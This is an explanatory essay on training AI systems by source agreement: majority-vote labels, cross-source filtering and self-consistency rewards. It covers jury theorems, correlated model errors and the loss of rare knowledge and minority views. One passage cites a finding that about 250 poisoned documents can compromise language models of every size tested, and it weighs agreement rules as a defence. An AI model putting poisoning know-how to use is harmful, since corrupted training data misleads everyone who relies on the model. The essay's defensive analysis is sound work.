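# What training AI on consensus costs in rare correct knowledge and minority perspectives

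## What it means to train on agreement

Consensus training is any practice that keeps, labels or rewards training material for an AI system according to how many sources agree on it. A source can be a document, a person who labels data, a model, or one of several answers that a model gives to the same question. The field has no settled name for all these practices, so "consensus training" serves here as an umbrella term. Engineers who assemble web text speak of "cross-source agreement", while those who work on mathematical reasoning speak of "self-consistency" or "majority voting".

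These practices assume that a claim with many supporters is more likely to be right than a claim with few. That is true often enough to be useful. But some true claims have few supporters, because hardly anyone knows about them or because most people are wrong about the subject, and some judgements held by a minority are not mistaken. A system that accepts only what many sources support will lose some of these claims and judgements. How many it loses depends partly on where in training the rule applies.

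### How a language model gets its knowledge and manners

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that developers set in stages.

Pretraining is the longest stage, and most of a model's knowledge comes from it. The model receives a huge collection of text, called a corpus, and at every point predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After each error, an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters towards the right prediction. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models that the K2 Team built in the open. The largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining text were synthetic, meaning that other models had written or rewritten them, so a document in the corpus may not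 be a person's own words.

Pretraining already favours what many documents repeat, and an explicit agreement rule adds to that bias. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that a fact changes the parameters, on average, in proportion to how often it occurs in the corpus, and that updates from more common material often overwrite the weak trace left by a rare fact.

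Pretraining gives a model a good deal of knowledge but leaves it a poor assistant, and post-training improves how it responds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from demonstrations of good answers. In preference training, a person or a judge model compares answers to the same request, and the parameters shift towards the preferred one. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods and also aligns the smaller of its two models with a published charter of principles. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, receives a score called the reward, and shifts towards whatever scored well. In *K2-Horizon*, the score came from a verifier, a procedure that checks the outcome. Many questions have no such checker, so someone has to decide which answer is right or which tone is decent, and counting votes is an easy way to do that.

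### Where developers can require agreement

Agreement can determine which documents a model is trained on. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, gathered seven public collections of Arabic web text, grouped near-identical documents, and kept a document only if it appeared in at least two collections. This kept 54 billion of the 301 billion tokens of cleaned text, or 18%. Much of that drop came from removing duplicates. The agreement rule kept about 30% of the 178 billion tokens of distinct text.

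Selecting text by agreement generally worked well. A small test model trained on the matched text scored 0.161 on a scale where guessing earns zero, compared with 0.154 for the best single collection and 0.153 for all the distinct text together. But most documents in that best single collection had no match in any other. Alrashed and Orabona therefore call agreement a "sufficient" but not a "necessary" sign of quality.

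Agreement also enters training through labels, the answers that a dataset records for its items, such as "offensive" or "not offensive" for a comment. Several people, called annotators, usually judge each item, and an aggregation rule such as majority vote combines their judgements into one result. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the field treats disagreement among annotators as noise to remove. The review is openly hostile to this practice, but *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which uses majority voting itself, also describes it as common.

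Developers increasingly filter training data by agreement among models. *Youtu-VL* (2026), which describes a model that handles images and text, had several existing models cross-check candidate training samples and kept only those with a clear consensus. *Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) showed multiple-choice science questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 and dropped every question on which the two reached different conclusions. Physics accounted for 196 of the 273 training questions that the paper corrected or removed.

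How much such a rule discards depends on the agreement threshold, the number or share of sources that must support a claim. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used four models to check whether the evidence supported each of some 209,000 candidate answers to factual questions. When one model's approval sufficed, 27.3% of the candidates passed, and human checkers endorsed 64% of a sample of those. When three models had to approve, 9.4% passed and the checkers endorsed 96% of a sample. Multiplying each pass rate by its endorsement rate suggests that accepted good answers fell from about 17% of all candidates to about 9%. The stricter rule therefore removed nearly all the bad answers that the laxer rule had let through, but also roughly half of the good ones. Each sample held only 100 answers, so this is a rough estimate, but the loss is far too large to be sampling error.

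Reinforcement learning can use agreement when there is no verifier. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer the same question many times, took the most common answer as correct, and rewarded every attempt that matched it. That answer is a pseudo-label, a label that comes from a model or a vote and that training treats as known to be correct.

Finally, a system can hold back an answer until several models agree. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that favours outputs to which several models assign similar probability, and gives no answer when it finds no such overlap. This is a rule for using models, not for training them. It belongs with the other methods because it discards outputs for the same reason, and because the answers models give can later become training text.

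*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reserves "self-consistency" for a vote among repeated answers from one model and "cross-model consensus" for a vote among independently trained models. The difference matters because thirty answers from one model all share that model's gaps in knowledge.

### Why anyone would require it

The oldest reason to train on agreement is that it reduces random error. People get tired and click the wrong box, but they seldom do so on the same item. If three annotators each mislabel one yes-or-no item in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong on fewer than three items in a hundred. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* cites an analysis in which the error rate falls exponentially as more workers label each item. This benefit depends mostly on the mistakes being unrelated. The jury theorems, which state when a majority beats a single judge, make that condition precise.

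*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a majority vote among a model's sampled answers can be wrong. The sample may, by chance, miss the model's most probable answer, or that answer may itself be false. Drawing more samples corrects only the first kind of error.

A related reason is that models fabricate. They produce fluent but untrue statements, and Badhe and colleagues report that they do so especially on rare or thinly documented topics. An invented date may well change the next time, so asking again, or asking another model, exposes many inventions. But the true answer on a rare topic also has few backers, so a filter against fabrication is most likely to discard true answers on the same topics where it has the most fabrication to remove.

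Privacy is a different reason to train on agreement. Training data can contain medical notes or private letters, and a model may reveal what it read. One remedy is to divide the data among many "teacher" models that are never released. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy techniques, describes giving users a "student" model that learns only from the teachers' combined answers. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) explains that the point of such schemes is to prevent any single record from changing the vote much. The loss of rare information is therefore deliberate, but the vote cannot distinguish a patient's private diagnosis from the only written report of a drug's side effect, which should not be hidden.

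Developers also turn to majorities when values are in dispute. A company that must decide what counts as an insult needs some rule, and a majority vote of annotators seems less arbitrary than the project leader's taste. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models' labels with those of three human coders and found that the models generally agreed more with the coders' majority than with individual coders. As the paper notes, this closer agreement does not make the labels more accurate, because the vote may have overridden a defensible minority reading. Preference training has the same problem. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), it combines many people's comparisons into one reward, which may encode the majority's view.

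The last reason is that training data can be deliberately corrupted. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 corrupted documents were enough to compromise models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Requiring confirmation from separate publishers would limit any one bad actor's influence, as long as the confirmations really are separate. Kalai and colleagues accept that this can also exclude a lone "genius" model, because a rule that cannot distinguish it from a malicious one has to reject both. Their argument is sound for a system that has only the votes to go on, but it is weaker wherever someone can check the lone answer by other means.

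### Three kinds of minority

An answer can get few votes for several reasons. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) traces disagreement among annotators to poor instructions or careless work, ambiguous text, and real differences in perspective. Voting is a good way to remove careless work, but a consensus rule should not discard three other kinds of cases, which need different treatment.

**Rare knowledge** consists of true claims that few sources mention. If only one website records that a village bakery closes on Tuesday afternoons, a rule requiring two sources deletes that fact even though nobody disputes it, because the rule treats a lack of confirmation as disagreement. Badhe and colleagues sort such knowledge into small languages and dialects, less documented cultures, specialist fields, and events that are either very recent or poorly digitised. One of the Arabic collections of Alrashed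 and Orabona holds text from about 680,000 PDF files, of which only about 5,500 have a match in another collection. The rule would drop more than 99% of this collection, and nothing suggests that the documents it would drop are worse than the rest.

The remedy for rare knowledge is to check whether the single source's author had reason to know and whether anything contradicts it. A rule that counted contradictions instead of confirmations would not discard a bakery's opening hours just because only one source listed them.

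An **outvoted minority** gives the right answer while a larger number of sources give a wrong one. Suppose five colleagues say the train leaves at 8:15 because they remember last year's timetable, while a sixth has read the new one, which lists 8:05. The five share a cause for their error, so polling ten more colleagues will probably add more votes for 8:15 than for 8:05.

A vote among a single model's answers can also discard a correct one. *TRUER* (2026) sampled 32 answers to each mathematics question and compared how often at least one was correct with how often the vote picked a correct answer. The vote did so less often, which means that on some questions the model had produced the right answer but the vote chose a wrong one.

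Evidence other than votes helps here, such as the printed timetable, a proof, or a record of who has been right before. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tried something similar by presenting the system with retrieved counter-evidence on medical questions where all eight candidate answers agreed. Wrong unanimous answers changed more often (14.0 to 26.5% of cases) than correct ones (3.3 to 5.5%), though most of the wrong answers did not change.

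A **value minority** is a group whose defensible judgements differ from those of most others on a question where there may be no fact that proves either side wrong. Suppose a family argues over whether to tell a frail grandmother that her grandson has been arrested. Everyone knows the same facts, but four would spare her and two think she has a right to know. No further evidence would show that the two are mistaken. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) calls disagreement in such tasks "constitutive" and argues that, because no single correct label exists, the goal should be to estimate a set of numbers covering the different perspectives. Even when every vote is sincere, a majority label of "spare her" misreports the situation because it omits the four-to-two split. The remedy is to keep the split, and then to decide openly how a system should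 act on it.

The same adjustment can help one kind of minority but not another. Lowering the threshold from two sources to one keeps the bakery's hours, but the 8:05 train is still dropped whenever it conflicts with the 8:15, and the family still has a single label. Better fact-checking would recover the 8:05 train but would not help the grandmother.

Disagreements between annotators can be hard to classify as differences in knowledge or in values. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* cites work from 2023 arguing that when few annotators belong to the group a statement targets, the majority may be systematically wrong about whether the statement is hateful. Those few may recognise a coded slur that the others have never met, which someone can verify. Or everyone may understand the words equally well but disagree about what is acceptable. The vote count looks the same in both cases, so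 someone has to ask the annotators for their reasons, which is no longer possible with a dataset that stores only the majority label.

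## When a majority is more reliable than one source

The jury theorems are named after their usual example, a jury deciding between guilt and innocence. They apply only to questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on what the voters think, such as the time of a train. Philosophers dispute whether value judgements, such as what to tell a grandmother, meet that condition, so the theorems may not help with them.

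### Condorcet's theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785, in his *Essai sur l'application de l'analyse à la probabilité des décisions*. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, on which an odd number of sources vote. The theorem has two premises. Every source has the same competence, meaning the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half. The sources are also independent, so one source's being right or wrong gives no information about whether another is. The probability that the majority of n sources is right is then

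P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every whole number k above n/2.

Here k is the number of sources that are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sources out of n. With three sources of competence 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648.

According to the theorem, this probability rises toward certainty as the panel grows. List and Goodin's *Epistemic Democracy* (2001) gives 0.753 for 11 sources and 0.979 for 101 when each source has a competence of 0.6.

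To see why, add two sources to a panel. They can change the result only if a single vote decided it and both of them vote against the winning side. They may rescue a panel that was one vote short of a correct majority, or spoil one that had a correct majority by one vote. If the panel had 2m − 1 sources, the probability of a rescue minus the probability of spoiling is

C(2m − 1, m) · (p(1 − p))^m · (2p − 1).

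This is positive whenever p is above one half, so every extra pair helps. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles close to p as the panel grows. If p is above one half, that share is a majority, so a large panel's majority is almost certain to be right.

When p is below one half, the difference is negative, so each extra pair of sources makes the majority less reliable. If each source is right 40% of the time, the majority of 101 sources is right about 2% of the time.

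A panel needs more sources when their competence, the probability p that each is right, is closer to one half. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses a standard bound, under which a majority of n competent sources errs with probability at most e^(−2n(p − ½)²). Because the bound squares the distance from one half, it takes a hundred times as many sources of competence 0.51 as of competence 0.6 to get the same guarantee. With 1,001 sources of competence 0.51, the majority is right with probability 0.737.

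Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that the majority among 100,000 voters would be right with probability 0.99999999987 even if each voter had only a 0.51 chance of being right. They take this as evidence against the premises behind the calculation, since real electorates of that size are plainly not infallible.

### Why sources err together

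Independence is the premise that usually fails. Sources can be dependent even if they do not consult each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that votes can also be linked through common causes, which are factors that influence more than one vote. These include shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as a hot room.

Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine that in late 2007 a government asks a group of economists whether a recession is coming, and stops them from talking to each other. If the published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will make the same mistake. Asking more economists will not help if they all read the same figures. The same is true of the colleagues who remember last year's train timetable, and of language models trained on overlapping text.

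Holding the common causes fixed removes the link between the sources' errors. Once an observer knows that the bank figures were misleading, learning that one economist got it wrong gives no further information about whether the next one did. The **conditional jury theorem** uses this idea. It requires sources to be independent given the circumstances, and each to be more than 50% likely to be right in all circumstances that can arise. If both premises hold, the majority again becomes more reliable as the number of sources grows, and its reliability approaches certainty.

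The usual version of this theorem assumes that votes are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Fixing the answer accounts for one kind of link between votes, which Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate with a court in *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter. If guilt is easier to recognise than innocence, jurors will tend to be right together when the defendant is guilty. But misleading evidence can still link their errors even with the answer fixed. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a model calibrated on the votes of 28 language models and finds that such remaining dependence leaves some error however large the committee is.

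Holding every common cause fixed would make the independence premise plausible, but then the competence premise fails. In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) considers a judge who decides most criminal cases correctly but is usually wrong when an innocent defendant confesses to protect the real murderer. Across all cases, such judges are competent, but their errors are linked. Within one particular case, their errors may be independent, but we can't assume the judges are competent.

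Dietrich gives a simple check on whether independence holds across cases. Suppose 99 of the first 100 voters were wrong. We would expect the next to be wrong too, because something about the case is probably misleading, but independence rules out that inference.

Competence can also fail when the truth is surprising or very specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a panel that votes on whether the global temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Its members will nearly always say no and be right, but if 2.3 degrees is the true figure, nearly all of them will be wrong. For the same reason, a filter that accepts or rejects detailed claims by majority vote could be highly accurate overall while rejecting most of the claims that are both surprising and true.

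### When some questions are misleading

Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a **competence-sensitive jury theorem** that allows for misleading questions, on which the typical source is more likely to be wrong than right. The theorem still assumes that sources are independent given the circumstances, but it lets competence vary from question to question. It requires only that, for any positive ε, a competence of ½ + ε is at least as probable as a competence of ½ − ε. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as probable as one of 0.3.

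Under these premises a larger majority is still at least as reliable as a smaller one, but it no longer approaches certainty. Its reliability approaches

P(p > ½) + ½ · P(p = ½).

As the number of sources grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the sources' shared circumstances point towards the truth, plus half the probability that those circumstances are neutral. This follows from the law of large numbers. The majority of a very large group is almost always right on questions where each source is more likely to be right than wrong, almost always wrong where each is more likely to be wrong, and right half the time where the chances are even. Adding sources cancels out the mistakes that each makes separately, such as a slip of attention, but leaves the mistakes they share.

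Suppose competence is 0.7 on 90% of questions and 0.3 on the other 10%, which are misleading. A single source is then right 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). The table gives the accuracy of larger panels.

| Number of sources | Right on ordinary questions | Right on misleading questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% | 72.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 83.7% |
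| 101 | 99.999% | 0.001% | 90.0% |

Out of a thousand questions, a single source answers 660 correctly, including 30 misleading ones. A majority vote among 101 sources answers 900 correctly, but essentially none of the misleading ones. The vote gains 270 correct answers and loses 30, even though about 30 of the 101 sources answer a typical misleading question correctly. A developer who looks only at average accuracy will see a 24-point improvement but not the loss.

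The average still rises because there are nine ordinary questions for every misleading one. By the earlier formula, going from one source to three adds 8.4 points on ordinary questions, where competence is 0.7, and subtracts 8.4 points on misleading ones, where it is 0.3.

Average competence above one half is not enough for this result. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half the questions are easy, with competence 0.99, and half are difficult, with competence 0.49. A single source is right 74% of the time, but the majority of a very large group is right only 50% of the time, because it gets every difficult question wrong. Accuracy falls slowly as the group grows, because 0.49 is so close to one half. By List and Goodin's figures, the majority of a group of 101 would still be right about 71% of the time.

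Misleading questions that cluster in one subject are a more practical worry. Suppose 80 of the thousand questions in the main example concern one dialect, and 60 of those are misleading. On the dialect questions, a single source is right 40% of the time, but a large majority is right only 25% of the time. Overall accuracy still rises from 66% to 90%, so only a separate check on the dialect questions would reveal that voting had made the system worse at them.

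It is also a mistake to put average competence into Condorcet's formula when some questions are easy and others are hard. With a competence of 0.66 on every question, a majority of 101 would make fewer than one error per thousand questions, but in the example it makes a hundred. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) make the same point in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*.

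Even unanimity offers limited reassurance. Suppose both answers are equally likely before the vote, and 11 sources then agree. If competence were 0.7 on every question, the probability that they are right would be above 99.99%. In the example, it is just under 90%, and further agreement can never raise it above 90%.

Repeated answers from one language model fit this theorem unusually well, because each answer is an independent draw once the question and settings are fixed. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that as the number of answers grows, the accuracy of a vote among them approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. They tested this on 13 open-weight models of 3 to 20 billion parameters, with up to 30 answers per question on five benchmarks. Their predicted accuracies differed from the observed ones by about half a percentage point on average.

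Voting helped much less than in the 90/10 example. Going from two answers to 30 raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the benchmark. Most models gave nearly the same answer every time, so their competence on any one question tended to be close to one or zero. If the competences in the example were 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, a single source would be right 89.2% of the time, and a majority vote among many sources would reach only 90%. The two models that reasoned before answering gave more varied answers, and going from one answer to 30 raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points.

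The votes also discarded many correct answers. At least one of the 30 answers was right for 54.4% of grade-school mathematics problems, but the vote was right for only about 34%. Across the five benchmarks, this gap ranged from 4.8 to 20.1 percentage points. Some of the discarded correct answers on multiple-choice benchmarks must have been lucky guesses, though luck is a less plausible explanation on mathematics problems. The prompts asked for the answer before any reasoning, so the gap could differ for models used normally.

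Better evidence or reasoning can raise the limit, but more votes cannot. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let the models revise their answers after reading those of their peers, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 34% to 62%. Reading one peer's answer helped almost exactly as much as reading 29. They note that much of the gain probably came from the chance to reason before committing to an answer.

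### Sources of unequal competence

Condorcet's theorem and both of its successors assume that all sources are equally competent on a given question. Without that assumption, a larger panel can be worse than a smaller one, even if every source is independent and better than chance.

Suppose a developer has one source that is right 90% of the time and adds two that are each right 60% of the time. The majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. The new sources change the result only when both disagree with the first, and in those cases the first is more likely to be right. The two new sources would each have to be right at least 75% of the time to avoid making the result worse. In the worst case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a panel that keeps adding weaker sources can end up no better than a coin toss.

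Language models differ widely in competence, and a majority vote among them is often less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to shared errors, but weaker models outvoting stronger ones could also have contributed, and these three figures are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

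Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar shortfall when they combined five different models. The best combination was right on 83.2% of questions, while its strongest member was right on 86.8%. But the average member was right on only 61%, so the vote was far better than a model picked at random. A developer whose test results show which model is best can use that model or give it more weight. Without such results, the vote is the safer choice.

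The problem above arises when a developer starts with the best sources and keeps adding weaker ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann report in their handbook chapter that larger panels are again more reliable if the developer draws each panel at random from a fixed pool of independent sources that are all better than chance. This gives some support for asking more annotators when nobody knows which ones are good.

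### More than two possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one may get less than half the votes. It can still win under plurality voting, in which the answer with the most votes wins. List and Goodin proved that the correct answer is the most likely winner if the sources are independent and each is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong answer. Under these conditions, its probability of winning approaches certainty as the number of sources grows.

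With five options, for example, each source might choose the correct one with probability 0.3, three wrong ones with probability 0.2 each, and the last with probability 0.1. A single source is wrong 70% of the time, but the correct answer gets more votes than any other 81% of the time among 101 sources and 98% of the time among 301. How reliably it wins depends on its lead over the most popular wrong answer. If there are three options, and each source chooses the correct one with probability 0.34 and the two wrong ones with probability 0.33 each, the correct answer wins outright less than half the time, even among 1,001 sources.

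This matters when choosing an agreement threshold. If each source picks the correct answer with probability 0.4 and each of two wrong answers with probability 0.3, plurality voting in a large panel will usually choose the correct answer. But a rule that requires more than half of 101 sources to agree would accept it only about 2% of the time.

Extra options make a vote more reliable only if wrong votes are spread among them, and often they aren't. On the questions about Colombian law, the models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When wrong votes are that concentrated, a question with four options behaves much like a question with two, and the vote gives the wrong answer whenever the favored wrong option is more popular than the correct one.

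When the answer is a number, the usual way to combine sources is to average them. The average approaches the true value only if overestimates and underestimates cancel out on each question. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Each model tended to err in the same direction every time it answered a given question, so averaging its repeated estimates reduced the error by only about 6%. Models from different developers shared only some of their biases, so averaging across five of them reduced the error by about 26% compared with the average model of the five, and the result was also more accurate than the best one.

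### Why the majority can still be the better bet

The majority is wrong on every misleading question in the 90/10 example, but improving on the vote would require knowing which questions are misleading. The votes do not contain that information, because a split of about 70 to 30 is typical of both kinds of question. Goodin and David Estlund make the same point with a large electorate that splits 60 to 40, where average competence could be either 0.60 or 0.40 and the split alone is not enough to tell which.

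Looking at the evidence instead of the votes may not help either. Dietrich notes that an observer can often see which answer the evidence favours, and so predict how most people will vote. But the observer can't tell whether the evidence is misleading without already knowing the correct answer.

In the example, someone who cannot identify the misleading questions does best by following the majority. A large majority is right 90% of the time, a random source 66%, and the minority 10%. Dietrich also argues that a source that is usually wrong can become usually right by reversing its answers, so general incompetence should not last once someone notices it. Reversing answers does not help with the misleading 10% of questions, however, unless something identifies them.

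A warning sign must be quite accurate to justify overruling the majority. Because ordinary questions are nine times as common as misleading ones, the sign must be more than nine times as likely to appear on a misleading question as on an ordinary one. Suppose it appears on 80% of misleading questions and 5% of ordinary ones. Reversing the majority wherever it appears would raise accuracy from 90% to 93.5%. If it appeared on 10% of ordinary questions instead, the same policy would lower accuracy to 89%.

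This is a good reason to use a majority vote when a single answer is needed. It is a weaker reason to delete the minority answers from a dataset, since a dataset can store them alongside the majority's answer, and the vote can then be corrected if later evidence contradicts it.

The jury theorems also do not justify deleting facts that few sources mention, such as the village bakery's hours. In the model that Dietrich and Spiekermann use, every source must vote for one of the answers, so the theorems do not cover a question on which most sources are silent.

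## How many independent sources there really are

Ten websites that give the same date for a battle may all have copied it from one encyclopedia. If so, their agreement is no better evidence than the encyclopedia alone, but a simple count of sources will include all ten.

When two newspapers write up one press release in their own words, their shared origin is harder to spot than if the wording matched. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, use the term "root" for whatever process first produced the evidence for a claim. Roots belong to claims rather than whole documents, so two articles that take a crime figure from the same police report but interview different witnesses count as one source for the figure and two for what happened.

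Some agreement rules count copies by design. Alrashed and Orabona kept Arabic documents that appeared in two collections. A match meant that the same text had passed two teams' filters, not that two authors had confirmed its claims.

Language models can also agree because they learned from overlapping text, or because they all lack the same information. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law*, which tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions, has clear examples of such shared blind spots. Some of the hardest questions depended on a court ruling more recent than the models' training data, or on a resolution that the question mentioned but did not include. In other hard questions, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", but the models tended to choose a more concrete option.

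### Deriving the effective number

The effective number of sources is the number of independent sources that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. To derive it, suppose that each of n sources is right with probability p and gets a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of one score, a measure of its spread, is p(1 − p). If the sources are independent, the share that are right has variance p(1 − p)/n, so it tends to be closer to p when there are more sources.

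Now suppose that every pair of sources has error correlation r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs then adds r · p(1 − p) to the variance of the total. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the vote share:

p(1 − p)/n · (1 + (n − 1)r).

As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out, this does not shrink to zero as n grows, but approaches p(1 − p)r. For m independent sources the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

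m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine sources with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2, independent sources. If two sources with that correlation are each wrong on 30% of questions, both are wrong on 18%, compared with 9% if they were independent.

| Error correlation | 3 sources | 9 sources | 100 sources | Unlimited sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
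| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last column is 1/r, a ceiling that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also derives. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) turns the effective number into a rough estimate of how often the majority is right, by assuming that the vote share follows a normal curve:

Φ((p − ½) / √(p(1 − p)/m)),

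where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

### What the formula leaves out

The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, but that alone doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, notes that even with three voters, the majority's accuracy also depends on how often all three are right together. Suppose that three sources are each right 70% of the time and every pair has an error correlation of 0.2. The effective number is then 2.1, however the errors are grouped. If a source errs either alone or together with both of the others, the majority is right 87% of the time. If most errors occur when two sources are wrong and the third is right, the majority can be right only 60% of the time, less often than a single source.

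A low correlation also doesn't guarantee that a large panel will be reliable. The earlier sources, with a competence of 0.7 on ordinary questions and 0.3 on the 10% that are misleading, have an error correlation of only 0.064, yet their majority can never be right more than 90% of the time. If their competence were instead 0.78 on half the questions and 0.54 on the other half, the average competence (0.66) and the correlation would be the same, but a majority of 1,001 sources would be right 99.7% of the time.

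The difference is that in the second case competence never falls below one half. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves the general rule that shared causes of error set a minimum error rate for a vote exactly when they can push the voters' accuracy below chance. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates this minimum for models that share a single normally distributed influence. If each model is right 70% of the time and the influence accounts for half of the variation behind their errors, a majority vote is wrong at least 23% of the time, however many models vote.

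### What measurements of AI models show

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose between two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it differed from their majority.

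Kohli calculated the error correlation for each of the 36 pairs among the nine models and put the average into the formula above. On the main dataset the average was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48. On a fourth task, choosing the better of two responses to a request, the correlation was 0.44, which gives 1.99 effective votes.

This dependence made the vote much less accurate. On the main dataset, the majority was right on 72.0% of items, while Kohli's simulation of independent models with the same error patterns predicted about 94%. The normal approximation gives 71% using the models' average accuracy of 67.5% and 2.18 effective votes, so the effective number predicts the result well here. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Sasahara and colleagues observe that a user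 cannot tell a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the answer key is a majority vote. Of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity explains little of the dependence. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67.

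Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. This comparison favours people, since the same people set the answer key. The estimate draws labels at random from the pooled total, so it would miss any tendency of particular annotators to make the same mistakes.

On the Colombian law questions, the majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model. Weak models outvoting strong ones cannot fully explain this, because if models with the same individual accuracies had erred independently, their majority would have been right more than 98% of the time. The 15 models averaged 74.6% accuracy. The majority of three independent models with that accuracy would have been right 83.9% of the time, so the 15 models did about as well as three independent ones.

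At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, and the paper concludes that the models collectively "know" the answers. That is too generous, because scoring 98.4% would require already knowing the correct option and picking a model that had chosen it, whereas a voting rule uses only the votes. On 22 questions only one to three models were right, and a rule that picked the answers of such small minorities would also reject the majority's answer on many questions where the majority is right.

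Luck also inflates the 98.4% figure. Each question had four options, so 15 models guessing at random would produce at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% is an upper bound for any rule that picks among the models' answers, and voting rules may all fall well short of it.

Dependence can be even stronger on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, which would make three people worth 1.9 to 2.5. Zhang found a correlation of 0.96 among three models that gave daily advice on stocks. All three nearly always gave the same advice, "buy", so a price movement made them all right or all wrong.

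These numbers are comparable only if they are all based on errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models gave the equivalent of 1.6 independent evaluations, but it calculated this from the correlation between their answers. Models also give the same answer when they are all right, so this method can make accurate models look more dependent on each other than they are.

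### Grouping records by origin

The most direct remedy for copying is to count origins instead of documents. Liu, Zhou and Wang describe a system that groups records that share an origin, removes exact repeats but keeps any additional details, and limits how much each group can contribute.

In one experiment, four models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters read evidence for both sides of a question. The 160 words supporting one side stayed the same, and only the boundaries between records changed. When one source's text was split into four records, the models' preference for that side rose by 10 to 33 percentage points. When text from four sources was merged into one record, that preference fell by 9 to 32 points. The models read this evidence just before answering, and copies in training data may have effects of a different size.

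The groups in this experiment came from existing annotations and web addresses. In other cases someone has to work out the groups, and the text alone may not be enough, because independent witnesses can use the same words and versions of one rumour can use different ones. Liu and colleagues prove that if the same visible text could have come from different sets of origins, no method that uses only the text can always group it correctly.

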